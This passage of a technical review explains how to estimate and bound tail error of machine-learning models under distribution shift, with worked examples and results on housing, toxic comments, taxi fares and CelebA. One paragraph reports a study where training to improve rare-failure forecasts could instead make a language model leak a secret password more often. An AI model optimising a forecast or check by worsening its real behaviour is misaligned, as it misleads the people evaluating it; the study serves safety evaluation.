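The tail size should match the smallest group or the largest shift that matters, but the test set has to be large enough to estimate the error in that tail. With 1,000 cases, a 1% tail contains ten, and the estimate's relative standard error in the earlier table is 10% for Gaussian noise and 17% for Laplace noise. A 5% or 10% tail would be easier to estimate, but it would give an upper bound on the error only for smaller shifts.

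Trying several tail sizes lets an evaluator pick the winner, and it also makes confidence intervals misleading. Each 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so the chance that at least one of several intervals misses is higher. The curve from Snell and colleagues avoids this because its 95% confidence covers all tail sizes together. An evaluator comparing m models divides the permitted error rate by m, so 95% confidence across ten models requires 99.5% confidence for each.

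This flexibility makes the guarantees somewhat less precise. Snell and colleagues recommend choosing a model by the metric that matters, since a model chosen for its mean gets a weaker tail guarantee. On MS-COCO, choosing the decision threshold by the tail instead of the mean tightened the guarantee for the worst tenth from 0.472 to 0.453, but loosened the guarantee for the mean from 0.088 to 0.107.

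### Extrapolating beyond the observed tail

When the tail of interest is smaller than one test case, as with the worst 0.01% on a test set of 1,000, the plain estimate is the largest observed loss. *Peaks-over-threshold* methods instead fit a curve to the excesses above a high threshold and extend it further into the tail. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) develops an estimator of this kind, with a bias correction and a confidence interval.

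A tail estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Suppose a tenth of losses exceed 4, by 2 on average, so worst-10% error is 6. If the excesses follow an exponential distribution, worst-0.1% error is 15.2. If they follow a generalised Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.5, it is 42. With 1,000 test cases, about 100 losses would exceed 4, and only one would be in the worst 0.1%.

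*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) studies this problem for AI systems that people may use billions of times. If one prompt in a hundred million leads to a serious failure, a test with a million prompts will probably miss it, but ten billion uses will include about a hundred such prompts. The paper uses a method by Jones and colleagues (2025) that gives each test input a continuous score for how close the system came to failing, then fits a straight line relating the highest scores to the logarithm of how rare they are. If each tenfold increase in rarity adds 2 points and the highest of 1,000 scores is about 10, the forecast for the highest of a million is about 16. The method forecasts the maximum rather than a tail mean, but both depend on the same unobserved part of the distribution.

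Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into three parts. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or, when the tail is heavier than exponential, too low. The test set may also lack a rare kind of input that produces much higher scores, and extending a line through the other scores cannot predict those.

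For all eleven language models tested on real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecasts underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. In one example, a line fitted to the 50 highest scores from 250 prompts gave a forecast for 2,050 other prompts that was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the models instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split the training inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, then trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A version that changes the model as little as possible cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. Without a safeguard, training could also improve the forecast by making the model worse. In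 one run of the password game, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method blocks updates that would raise an input's risk score, but an update made for one input can still raise another's. They tested the trained models only on new examples of the kinds of input used in training, so it is unclear whether the forecasts would hold for other kinds.

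## How can target tail error be estimated with few or no target labels?

An evaluator moving a model to a new hospital or region may have thousands of inputs from the target domain but few outcomes, or none. *Importance weighting* makes up for the missing labels by weighting the labelled source cases so that their mix resembles the target's. Each case's weight is its density ratio, which the evaluator estimates from inputs alone. For n source cases and tail size α, the procedure is:

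1. Estimate the weight of each case, then rescale the weights so that they average 1.
2. Sort the cases from the largest loss to the smallest.
3. Working down the list, add up weight × loss until the weights reach αn. Count only part of the last case's weight if necessary.
4. Divide the sum by αn.

Without the rescaling, the estimated shares of the target could add up to more than 100%. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that, for this reason, raw weights may not produce a valid distribution.

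Suppose ten source cases have losses of 10, 6, 2 and seven 1s. Cases like the one with a loss of 6 are three times as common in the target, so that case gets a weight of 3 and the other nine get 7/9 each. With α = 0.2, the weights in the tail must add up to 2. The loss of 10 supplies 0.78 of this and the loss of 6 supplies the other 1.22:

worst-20% error = (0.78 × 10 + 1.22 × 6) ÷ 2 = 7.56

| | Unweighted | Weighted |
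|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 2.5 | 3.28 |
| Worst-20% error | 8 | 7.56 |
| Effective sample size | 10 | 6.9 |

The mean rises because a loss of 6 is above average. The tail error falls because the loss of 10 has become rarer and fills less of the tail. An evaluator who knew only that the mean had risen could not tell whether the tail error had risen or fallen.

### Estimating the weights

The usual way to estimate a density ratio is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives an input a 75% probability of coming from the target, that input's weight is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) prefers this to estimating the two densities separately, which is difficult even with a moderate number of input variables.

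Unequal weights leave the estimate with less information than the number of cases suggests. The *effective sample size* is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, the effective sample size is 100 ÷ 14.4, or about 6.9. It can fall quickly as the domains differ more. If the only input is normally distributed with the same spread in both domains, but its mean is d standard deviations higher in the target, the effective sample size is about e^(−d²) times the actual one. For 10,000 source cases, that is about 3,700 when d = 1, 180 when d = 2 and 1 when d = 3.

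An adequate effective sample size doesn't guarantee a reliable tail estimate, because it is calculated from the weights alone, without the losses. If one of 1,000 cases has 5% of the total weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective sample size is still 294. But if that case also has the largest loss, it makes up half of the worst tenth.

Evaluators often limit the largest weights to make the estimate more stable. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses *relative density ratios*, which divide the target density by a mixture of the target and source densities. With an equal mixture, a ratio of 50 becomes 1.96, and no ratio can exceed 2. The weighted cases then represent a population between the source and the target. If the cases that are much more common in the target are also the hard ones, limiting their weights makes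 the estimate of tail error too low.

### What weighting assumes

Weighting works only if a given input leads to the same outcomes in both domains, and if every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source.

The first assumption is stricter for the tail than for the mean. Suppose the loss on one kind of case is always 2 in the source, but is 0 or 4 with equal probability in the target. A weighted estimate of the mean would still be right, because the expected loss is unchanged, but the weighted source data would contain none of the losses of 4. Unlabelled target inputs can't reveal such a change. In Liu and colleagues' census example, most of the fall in accuracy in Puerto Rico came from a relation shift, so even perfect weights on the Californian records would not have accounted for that part of the fall.

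Unlabelled inputs can show that the second assumption fails. If 5% of target inputs are unlike anything in the source, they could make up half of the worst 10% of target errors. An evaluator should therefore report the share of target inputs that the source doesn't cover.

### Why errors in the weights matter more in the tail

*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) addresses the closely related problem of using records of past decisions to estimate the distribution of rewards under a new decision rule. It then calculates CVaR and other measures from that distribution. If losses lie between 0 and D, and the estimated share of cases at or below each loss value is off by at most ε, the estimated mean loss is off by at most Dε. The estimated mean over the worst fraction α of cases can be off by as much as Dε/α, which for the worst tenth is ten times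 the limit for the overall mean.

For example, suppose hard cases each have a loss of 8.2 and all other cases have a loss of 0.2. Hard cases make up 2% of the source and 6% of the target, so their correct weight is 3. If the evaluator estimates the weight as 2, they will treat hard cases as only 4% of the target.

| | True weight | Estimated weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target mean | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
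| Target worst-10% error | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.6 |

Such mistakes are especially likely for hard cases. The largest weights belong to inputs that are rare in the source, so the evaluator has little data for estimating those weights, and the model had few similar training examples. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that a few large density ratios can substantially increase the variance of a weighted estimate.

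Another approach is to fit a model that predicts the loss from the inputs and average its predictions over the target inputs. For the tail of single losses, the model should predict each case's expected excess above a threshold η, because an expected loss averages away the noise that puts some cases in the tail. A *doubly robust* estimator combines this approach with weighting. It averages the predicted excess over the target inputs, then corrects this average by adding the weighted average of the prediction errors on the source cases. The result is right, apart from sampling error, if either the weights or the predictions are right. Huang and colleagues use this kind of estimator to reduce the variance of weighting. It doesn't protect against a relation shift, which makes both the predictions and the correction wrong.

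### Testing a limited set of plausible shifts

An evaluator who can't trust a single estimate can instead compute an upper bound on the error over a set of possible targets. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, build that set from changes to particular variables. The method needs labelled source data, a list of the variables whose distribution may change, the variables each one depends on, and a limit on the total size of the change. It returns the worst shift within the limit and the model's estimated mean loss under that shift.

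One example from Thams and colleagues is a hospital that might order more blood tests. In the source distribution, 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick patients are tested. Adding 1 to the log-odds of testing for everyone raises these shares to 50% and 88%. Thams and colleagues argue that such shifts are more realistic than worst-case subpopulations. In this example, the worst subpopulation at any tail size below 27% has every healthy patient tested and no sick patient tested.

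Searching for the worst shift by reweighting is slow and unreliable, so Thams and colleagues approximate the loss near the source distribution:

loss under shift δ ≈ source loss + slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ²

The slope and curvature are estimated from how the loss varies with the shifting variables in the source data, without density ratios. The approximation is most accurate for small shifts.

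The test used a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces and had 91.2% accuracy before any shift. The shifts changed the frequency of attributes such as baldness and lipstick among different groups, and the search covered 31 such changes at once. The table gives averages over 100 simulated validation sets.

| How the shift was found | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
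| Approximation | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Importance weighting | 82.1% | 88.9% |

The weighted search found a milder shift and greatly overestimated its effect. When Thams and colleagues used weighting only to evaluate the shift that the approximation had found, it was about as accurate as the approximation. The problem therefore seems to be the search, which favours shifts whose estimated loss is too high by chance.

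Thams and colleagues tested only mean losses, but their method accepts any loss. To bound the tail error, an evaluator can fix a threshold η, find the highest mean excess of the loss above η under any permitted shift, divide it by α and add η. Rockafellar and Uryasev's function F(η) is never below the tail error, so the result is a valid upper bound, apart from estimation and approximation errors. The bound covers only the permitted shifts, so it would not cover, for instance, a change in how the faces look for people with the same attributes.

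### Using a causal diagram

A method that does not limit the size of a change needs other information to rule out impossible targets. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) uses labelled data from one or more source domains and a causal diagram. The diagram shows which variables affect which, and marks those whose mechanism may differ in the target. The algorithm searches over models of the target that agree with the data and the diagram, and returns the highest mean loss among them. With enough data, this is the lowest upper bound that the assumptions allow.

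The test used images of handwritten digits, and a classifier had to decide whether each digit was at least five. The digit's colour agreed with the correct answer 90% of the time in one source domain and 80% in the other. In the diagram, this agreement could change in the target domain.

| Classifier | Highest possible target error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | about 95% |
| DRO over the two source domains | 90% |
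| IRM | 65% |
| Trained on greyscale images | 25% |

The first three classifiers could do worse in the target than random guessing, which has an error rate of 50%. The greyscale classifier couldn't use colour, so a change in colour couldn't affect it.

Using only the causes of the outcome as inputs doesn't always give the lowest worst-case error. In a simulated example by Jalaldoust and colleagues, a classifier that used only direct causes had a 20% error rate in every domain. Another used a variable that the outcome affects through a mechanism that was the same in every domain, and its error rate was between 3% and 5%. A third had error rates of 1% and 4% in the two source domains, but its error rate could reach 90% in the worst target domain.

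The theory bounds the mean of any function of the recorded variables, so an evaluator could use it for the excess above a threshold, as with robustness sets. However, the bound isn't guaranteed to hold if the diagram leaves out a mechanism that changes. Jalaldoust and colleagues tested the theory on simulated or artificially coloured data, where they knew the right diagram.

### Allowing for variables that nobody recorded

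Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, address changes that a model's inputs don't capture, such as who wrote a text, or a feature of the text that the model's numerical representation leaves out. They start with labelled source texts and unlabelled target texts, and compute a doubly robust estimate of the target's mean loss. They then add an allowance for omitted variables:

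allowance = ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

Here σ is the root mean squared error of the model that predicts the loss, and ν is the square root of the mean squared density ratio. Both can be estimated from the data, but the evaluator must choose the other three. C_Y² is the fraction of the loss model's squared error that the omitted variables would remove, and C_D² is the proportion by which they would raise the mean squared density ratio. ρ measures how strongly the changes they would make to the predicted losses are correlated with the changes they would make to the density ratios.

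Suppose the estimated error rate is 20%, σ is 0.4 and ν is 1.2. If omitted variables could remove a quarter of the squared error and raise the mean squared ratio by a quarter, C_Y and C_D are both 0.5. With ρ at its maximum of 1, the allowance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.12, so the ceiling on the error rate is 32%. This ceiling applies to the mean error. For a ceiling on the worst 10%, the evaluator would apply the formula to the excess above a threshold and divide by α = 0.1, which multiplies the allowance for the excess by ten.

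Lin and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4.1 on competition maths problems. The source was the MATH problem set, and the two targets were altered versions of it. One had superficial changes, and the other changed the logic needed to solve the problems. The doubly robust estimate of error was too low for both targets, and further off when the logic had changed. As Lin and colleagues increased the assumed strength of the omitted variables, the ceiling reached the true error. But they needed target labels to find the strength at which this happened, so the test doesn't show that an evaluator without labels would have chosen it.

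They suggest estimating a plausible strength by hiding some known features and measuring how much those features would have mattered. In a separate experiment, they trained models to minimise the ceiling, and the best value of ρ × C_Y × C_D was about 0.8 for one dataset and 0.06 for another. A value carried over from a previous task could therefore be far too high or too low.

The maths test also shows that weights can look reassuring when the model used to estimate them misses the shift. When Lin and colleagues estimated density ratios with older language models, the mean squared ratio was close to 1, which corresponds to almost no loss of effective sample size. GPT-4.1's representation gave a much higher value for the target with altered logic, so the older models had apparently missed the difference between the two sets of problems.

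### Bounding the tail when some labels are hidden

Sometimes past decisions determine which target cases have labels. For instance, a bank sees repayments only on loans it granted. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) bounds the tail error in this setting for binary outcomes and losses with a known maximum. The evaluator chooses a number Γ that limits how far the odds of the outcome can differ between labeled and unlabeled cases with the same recorded attributes.

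Suppose a model predicts that no borrower will default, and the borrowers are alike on every recorded attribute. Outcomes are observed for half of them, and 4% of that half defaulted. If Γ is 2, the default rate in the unobserved half is between 2.0% and 7.7%. The overall error rate is then between 3.0% and 5.8%, and the worst-10% error is between 30% and 58%. More data of the same kind can't narrow this range. With a finite sample, the evaluator must also account for sampling error, which grows as labels become rarer for some kinds of case.

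If hidden outcomes can take any value, it may be impossible to tell even which of two models has the lower tail error. In an example from Mansouri, a quarter of the outcomes are observed, and half of those are 0 and half are 1. One model always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1, so their observed losses have the same distribution. If every hidden outcome is 0, the first model's worst-50% error is 25% and the second's is 100%, and these figures swap if every hidden outcome is 1.

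### The worst shift depends on the metric

A shift that is worst for the mean may not be the worst for the tail. Suppose only two shifts are possible for the ten cases at the start of this section. The first, described earlier, triples the weight of the loss of 6. The second gives the loss of 10 a weight of 1.5 and reduces the others equally. The first has the higher mean (3.28 against 2.92), but the second has the higher worst-20% error (9.0 against 7.56). An evaluator who finds the worst shift for the mean and then computes the tail error under it can therefore underestimate the worst possible tail error.

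Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, found a much larger gap between prediction errors and the quality of decisions. They used US census data to simulate a programme that gives limited help to the people a model ranks as most in need. They defined decision loss as the benefit lost by choosing recipients from the model's ranking instead of the true outcomes. For one set of income classifiers, the shift that maximised the misclassification rate caused, on average, only 14% as much decision loss as the worst shift for decisions.

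The target population with the worst prediction errors may not be the one with the worst decisions, because some prediction errors don't affect the decision. Ren and colleagues describe an emergency department where one type of patient has very noisy outcomes but almost never needs intensive treatment. A search for the worst prediction errors would fill the target with these patients, although nearly any allocation would serve them equally well. Allocation is harder in a target with many patients whose outcomes are easier to predict but whose needs vary widely.

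### What a few target labels add

Even a small random sample of labelled target cases can reveal a relation shift, which no amount of unlabelled data can do. But the sample alone gives a noisy estimate of tail error.

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a small labelled target sample with predictions for the unlabelled cases. The estimator averages the predictions over the unlabelled cases and corrects that average by the average prediction error on the labelled ones (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026). It is unbiased even if the predictions are biased. To use it for tail error, the evaluator can set a threshold η beforehand, perhaps from source data, and predict each case's excess over η.

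Suppose η is 2, α is 0.1 and the predicted excess averages 0.30 over 10,000 unlabelled target cases. On 200 labelled cases, the actual excess averages 0.05 more than predicted. The corrected mean excess is 0.35, so the estimate of F(η) is 2 + 0.35 ÷ 0.1 = 5.5, compared with 5.0 without the correction. If the predictions explain three quarters of the variance in the excess, the standard error is about half what the labelled cases alone would give. If the threshold η is poorly chosen, the estimate of tail error is too high on average.

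### Spending a labelling budget

An evaluator who can choose which target cases to label should oversample those likely to be in the tail, then correct the estimate for the oversampling. *Active Testing* (2021) introduced a general framework for selecting test cases to label in this way.

Suppose a model of the loss flags 100 of 1,000 target cases as likely to be hard, and the evaluator can label 100 cases. The excess loss above a threshold of 2 has a standard deviation of about 4 among the flagged cases and 0.5 among the rest. *Neyman allocation*, a standard rule from survey sampling, divides the labels in proportion to each group's size times its standard deviation. These products are 400 and 450, so the evaluator labels 47 flagged cases and 53 others, chosen at random within each group.

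If the average excess turns out to be 3.0 in the flagged group and 0.1 in the other, the evaluator weights each average by its group's share of the target:

mean excess = 0.1 × 3.0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.39

This gives a worst-10% error of about 2 + 3.9 = 5.9. Averaging the excess over all 100 labelled cases without the correction would give a mean excess of 1.46 and a tail error of 16.6, nearly three times as high. With the correction, the standard error is about 0.85, compared with 1.6 for 100 labels chosen at random.

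Cases not expected to be hard still need enough labels. Each of the 53 labeled cases in this group represents about 17 target cases, so if one had an unexpected excess of 10, the tail estimate would rise by 1.7. Without labels in this group, the evaluator could not discover that the loss model had missed part of the tail.

If earlier labels guide which examples are labelled next, the selection probabilities change at every step. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes the *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, which weights the labelled examples to remove the bias of a plain average. It estimates a mean loss, so the evaluator would again apply it to the excess above a fixed threshold.

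Mansouri's method for hidden labels leads to a different priority, because it aims to narrow the range of possible tail errors instead of reducing sampling error. For a fixed threshold, the value of revealing a label depends on

(range of possible outcome probabilities) × (difference in excess between the two outcomes) ÷ (cost of the label)

Suppose the loss is the Brier score and the tail consists of losses above 0.3. If the model gives an outcome a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.25 for either label, so knowing the label doesn't help estimate the tail, even though the model is as uncertain as it can be. If the model gives a probability of 0.95, the loss is either 0.0025 or 0.9025, so knowing the label could help because it determines whether the loss is in the tail.

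Mansouri tested this rule on past loans by hiding known repayments. Revealing about 16% of the hidden labels removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity when the rule chose the labels, compared with 16% when they were chosen at random. The rule gives low-priority cases no chance of selection, so the evaluator still has to rely on Γ to bound their outcomes. To get an unbiased estimate that doesn't depend on Γ, the evaluator can use the same priorities to set selection probabilities, as long as every case has some chance of being chosen.

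## What have tail metrics shown in tests on shifted domains?

When every target case has a label, an evaluator can compute the mean and tail errors directly and check whether they rank models in the same order. Chen and colleagues report both errors for a linear model of Californian house prices trained in several ways.

### House prices from east to west

Chen and colleagues sorted the records by longitude, trained on the eastern half and tested on the western fifth. They left out the 30% in between so that neighbouring districts would not appear on both sides. The move west changes the mix of coastal and inland homes. The main comparison has five methods:

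- ERM minimises the mean absolute error.
- Ridge regression minimises the MSE plus a penalty on steep slopes.
- CVaR training minimises the mean absolute error over the worst fraction α of the training cases, using Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula.
- Wasserstein DRO guards against populations that small movements of the inputs and prices could produce.
- Bulk DRO, Chen and colleagues' own method, minimises a weighted sum of the mean error and the highest possible error inside a bounded region that holds most of the source.

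Each method used the settings that gave the lowest mean absolute error on held-out geographic blocks in the east. The table gives errors in the west, in thousands of dollars.

| Method | Mean absolute error | RMSE | 98th percentile | Worst-2% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk DRO | 106.9 | 121.9 | 218.6 | 238.9 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 123.2 | 137.5 | 243.1 | 265.0 |
| ERM | 126.6 | 140.8 | 247.1 | 276.6 |
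| CVaR training | 129.9 | 144.0 | 247.3 | 272.5 |
| Ridge regression | 132.0 | 146.0 | 251.8 | 276.6 |

Bulk DRO does best on all four metrics, so it ranks first on both mean and tail error. Only ERM and CVaR training switch order between the two. CVaR training's mean error is $3,300 higher than ERM's, but its worst-2% error is $4,100 lower.

That reversal is too small to be strong evidence. The 98th percentile, where the worst 2% begins, is almost the same for ERM and CVaR training. The full dataset has 20,640 records, so the worst 2% of the western fifth is only about 83 records. If the absolute errors are roughly normal, each worst-2% figure has a standard error of about $3,400. A paired comparison would reduce this uncertainty, but neighbouring districts probably have similar errors, which would increase it. Chen and colleagues repeated every fit 100 times, but on the same records and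 the same split, so the results for each method barely varied and the repetitions can't show how the ranking would change in another region.

The worst-2% error is only 2.1 to 2.2 times the mean error for every method, whereas the ratio would be 3.3 if errors were normal and centred on zero. ERM's absolute errors have a mean of 126.6 and a standard deviation of about 62 (√(140.8² − 126.6²)). A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation has a worst-2% average of 276, almost exactly the reported figure. ERM is therefore far off for most of the western region, and its worst errors are the upper end of one broad distribution, with no sign of a separate group of failures.

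A bias in one direction would produce this pattern. The dataset's eight standard inputs include longitude, and every test home is west of every training home. A longitude slope fitted to the eastern training homes can shift all the western predictions in the same direction.

### Slopes, settings and a larger reversal

The formulas for the two best methods support this explanation. For a linear model, Wasserstein DRO adds a penalty to the mean absolute error that grows with the size of the slopes. Bulk DRO does something similar, because the highest absolute error inside its region is

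(error at the centre) + (half the price range) + t × (size of the slopes, scaled by the spread of the inputs)

where t sets the size of the region. Both methods therefore favour flatter models, which extrapolate less. CVaR training has no such term. Ridge regression does, but it came last on mean error, apparently because validation in the east chose the wrong penalty.

Chen and colleagues also report each method's results when they choose its setting by the worst-2% error on the test data. Nobody could do this in practice, but it separates differences between the methods from differences in how well they were tuned. The comparison below adds KL-DRO, which limits the average logarithm of the density ratio in the shifted population.

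| Method | Mean error, tuned in the east | Worst-2%, tuned in the east | Mean error, tuned on the test | Worst-2%, tuned on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk DRO | 106.9 | 238.9 | 93.1 | 212.3 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 123.2 | 265.0 | 98.1 | 225.5 |
| Ridge regression | 132.0 | 276.6 | 99.9 | 239.9 |
| KL-DRO | 126.6 | 276.4 | 111.1 | 224.1 |
| CVaR training | 129.9 | 272.5 | 118.9 | 264.7 |

A better penalty cuts ridge regression's mean error by about a quarter. That makes it roughly as good as bulk DRO with settings from the east, although ridge regression does not treat hard cases differently. Most of bulk DRO's lead over ridge regression in the main comparison could therefore come from tuning.

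CVaR training also improves and now beats ERM on both metrics. Its best tail size was 0.5, but the search in the east only went up to 0.2, so the original comparison excluded the milder versions of the method. The reversal in ranking between CVaR training and ERM depends on that limit.

The reversal is larger in the test-tuned results. Ridge regression's mean error is $11,200 lower than KL-DRO's, but its worst-2% error is $15,800 higher. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid very large pricing errors would have reason to choose KL-DRO, if they could find the right setting without western data.

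### Toxic comments

Chen and colleagues' second test uses CivilComments, the toxic-comment dataset from WILDS. They report mean accuracy and worst-group accuracy over its 16 groups (eight identities, each with two labels). The classifiers are linear models on fixed word counts.

When the groups are known, training can target the worst group directly. Sagawa and colleagues introduced the usual method, *group DRO*, in 2020. It keeps a weight for each group and alternates between raising the weights of groups with high loss and adjusting the model to reduce the weighted loss. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 1.0 and 0.5. With a step size of 1, the weights are multiplied by e^1.0 and e^0.5 and then rescaled to 0.62 and 0.38. If the losses stay the same, another round gives 0.73 and 0.27.

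CVaR training uses no group labels. With a tail size of 0.05 and a batch of 100 comments, it would train on the five with the highest loss, whatever they mention. The table also includes χ²-DRO, which limits the average squared density ratio, and a version of bulk DRO that adds a smoothed maximum loss to the group DRO objective.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1% | 2.2% |
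| CVaR training | 83.5% | 23.0% |
| χ²-DRO | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| Group DRO | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| Bulk DRO with groups | 82.8% | 51.6% |

Mean accuracy and worst-group accuracy rank ERM, CVaR training and group DRO in opposite orders. ERM has the highest mean accuracy but gets nearly everything wrong in its worst group. If toxic comments are uncommon, a classifier that rarely flags any comment would produce such a result, because it would miss most of the toxic ones. Compared with ERM, CVaR training lowers mean accuracy by 5.6 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 20.8. Group DRO lowers mean accuracy by 12.1 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 43.4, which suggests that knowing the groups helps considerably.

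Worst-10% error would not have distinguished between the methods in the table, because each has an error rate above 10% and would score 100%.

Worst-group accuracy also has a weakness in this test. A classifier that flagged comments by tossing a coin would be right about half the time in every group, so it would beat group DRO on worst-group accuracy and nearly match the best method. Its mean accuracy would also be about 50%, so the two figures need to be reported together. ERM with a lower threshold for flagging comments would be a useful extra baseline, since that change alone could raise its worst-group accuracy.

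The group objective seems to account for most of bulk DRO's gain. Without it, the method has a mean accuracy of 89.9% but a worst-group accuracy of 18.5%, below that of CVaR training. The result also depends on the classifier. With a linear model, bulk DRO had higher mean and worst-group accuracy than group DRO. When Chen and colleagues replaced the linear model with a small neural network on the same word counts, bulk DRO still had higher worst-group accuracy (48.5% against 42.5%) but lower mean accuracy (82.9% against 85.6%).

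Chen and colleagues kept the features simple to compare training objectives on equal terms. But features can matter more than objectives. The ERM baseline in the original WILDS benchmark reached 56.0% in the worst group, higher than any method in the table. Both of Chen and colleagues' tests also evaluate their own method, and the housing result comes from only one direction of shift.

### Noisy environments

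CVaR training lowers the tail error on its training data if the optimisation succeeds, but the tail error on the target domain may not fall. One reason is that noise can give a case or a whole environment a high error that no model could reduce. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* addresses this problem for whole environments. An environment's MSE is the square of its average error plus the variance of its errors.

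Suppose a model's predictions at one hospital are 2 too low on average, with an error variance of 1, so the MSE there is 5. At another hospital the predictions are right on average, but outcomes vary more and the error variance is 9, so the MSE is also 9. Training on the environment with the highest MSE would concentrate on the second hospital. If the variance there is irreducible noise, training can't lower it, and the bias at the first hospital remains.

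CVaR anchor regression takes the tail of only the squared average errors. It minimises

(average error variance over environments) + γ × (CVaR of the squared average errors)

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the squared average errors are 4 and 0, so the tail selects the first hospital.

One of the paper's simulations takes 80% of its data from ordinary environments, 10% from environments where one input is three times as noisy as usual, and 10% from environments where a different input shifts by 4. CVaR training on the MSE of whole environments did worse than ordinary anchor regression because it put more weight on the noisy environments. CVaR anchor regression, with a smaller penalty and a smaller tail, could reduce the error in both the ordinary and the shifted environments.

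The advantage of taking the tail depends on how the shifts are distributed. If the distribution is elliptical, as a normal distribution is, taking the tail has the same effect as raising the penalty in ordinary anchor regression, but the estimates vary more from sample to sample. Taking the tail helps when a few environments shift far in a direction that the others don't. In the paper's three simulations, smaller tails gave lower error once the training set had about 1,000 cases.

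The method can also overstate bias in small environments. With n cases, chance adds (error variance) ÷ n to the squared average error, so an unbiased model with an error variance of 9 would appear to have a squared bias of 0.9 in an environment with ten cases. Environments where this addition is large are more likely to fall in the tail.

The test on real data is to predict the logarithm of New York taxi fares. The training data are about 6 million trips from July 2019, with each of the 261 pickup zones treated as an environment. The test data are 202,790 trips from 235 zones in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The paper fits a linear model, boosted decision trees and a neural network, and measures each model's MSE in each zone. It then computes the mean and the worst-10% error over zones, weighting each zone by its number of trips.

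For all three types of model, lowering the tail size and the penalty together reduced worst-10% error at a similar mean error, so in this test the tail metric revealed differences between models that the mean did not. Loss quantiles also fell for tail sizes up to 0.2, which shows that the improvement extended beyond the zones with the largest errors.

The paper finds models with similar mean errors by comparing their errors in April. This is a fair way to show which trade-offs a method can reach, but a taxi company in July 2019 would have had to choose the penalty and the tail size without knowing the April errors.

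### Wrong labels and outliers

Wrong labels cause a similar problem for tail metrics computed over single cases. As shown earlier, a few wrong labels can dominate worst-10% error on a test set. If they occur in training data, CVaR training will push the model to fit them.

Zhai and colleagues addressed this in another 2021 paper, *DORO*, short for distributional and outlier robust optimisation. Their method drops a small fraction of the training cases with the highest losses, then applies the tail objective to the rest. Consider the earlier set of 25 losses, whose four largest are 9, 6, 4 and 3. Dropping the largest leaves 24, so the worst tenth is 2.4 cases, and its mean is

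(6 + 4 + 0.4 × 3) ÷ 2.4 = 4.67

compared with 6.8 before. If the loss of 9 came from a typing error, 4.67 is the better target for training. If it was a real failure, the method has just removed the case that most needed attention. The losses alone can't settle which it was.

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, measured how much weight tail training gives to wrong labels. In one test, they trained classifiers to detect smiles in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. They flipped some of the training labels and left the test labels correct. The table shows the results at a noise level of 10%, averaged over five runs. All four rules also use a penalty that discourages the model from relying on patterns that differ between environments.

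| How training weights the cases | Weight on wrong labels, relative to their share | Worst-environment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Highest losses only | 2.09 | 44.5% |
| CVaR | 2.03 | 46.2% |
| Environment-conditioned tail reweighting | 0.99 | 51.5% |

Both fixed tail rules gave mislabeled examples about twice their share of the weight, and both did worse than equal weights. The same happened on census data with 20% noise, where equal weights reached 80.6% in the worst group, CVaR 77.9% and the method of Wang and colleagues 80.5%. On CelebA at 20% noise, all four rules were within one percentage point of each other.

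The new method avoids giving extra weight to wrong labels, probably because a second network assigns the weights and receives only the inputs. Two photographs that look alike therefore get similar weights even if one has the wrong label. The effect resembles taking the tail of conditional risk instead of the tail of individual losses. This protects against labels that are wrong at random, but if wrong labels were concentrated on one kind of photograph, the network could still give them extra weight.

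The results for house prices are less clear. At a noise level of 0.2, the worst-environment MSE was 0.636 for the new method and between 0.684 and 0.700 for the others. At 0.4, the new method had the highest error, 0.643, compared with 0.613 for equal weights. Three of the four methods had lower errors at 0.4 than at 0.2, so variation between runs probably explains much of the ranking.

### Tail weights inside each environment

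Environment-conditioned tail reweighting is meant for targets that differ from the source in two ways, with misleading patterns that change between environments and rare cases that become more common. It rescales the weights within each environment, so a hard environment can't take over the training. The same weights also enter the penalty on unstable patterns. If the second network could give each case any weight it liked, and the penalty were absent, the weights would be proportional to

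e^(loss ÷ β)

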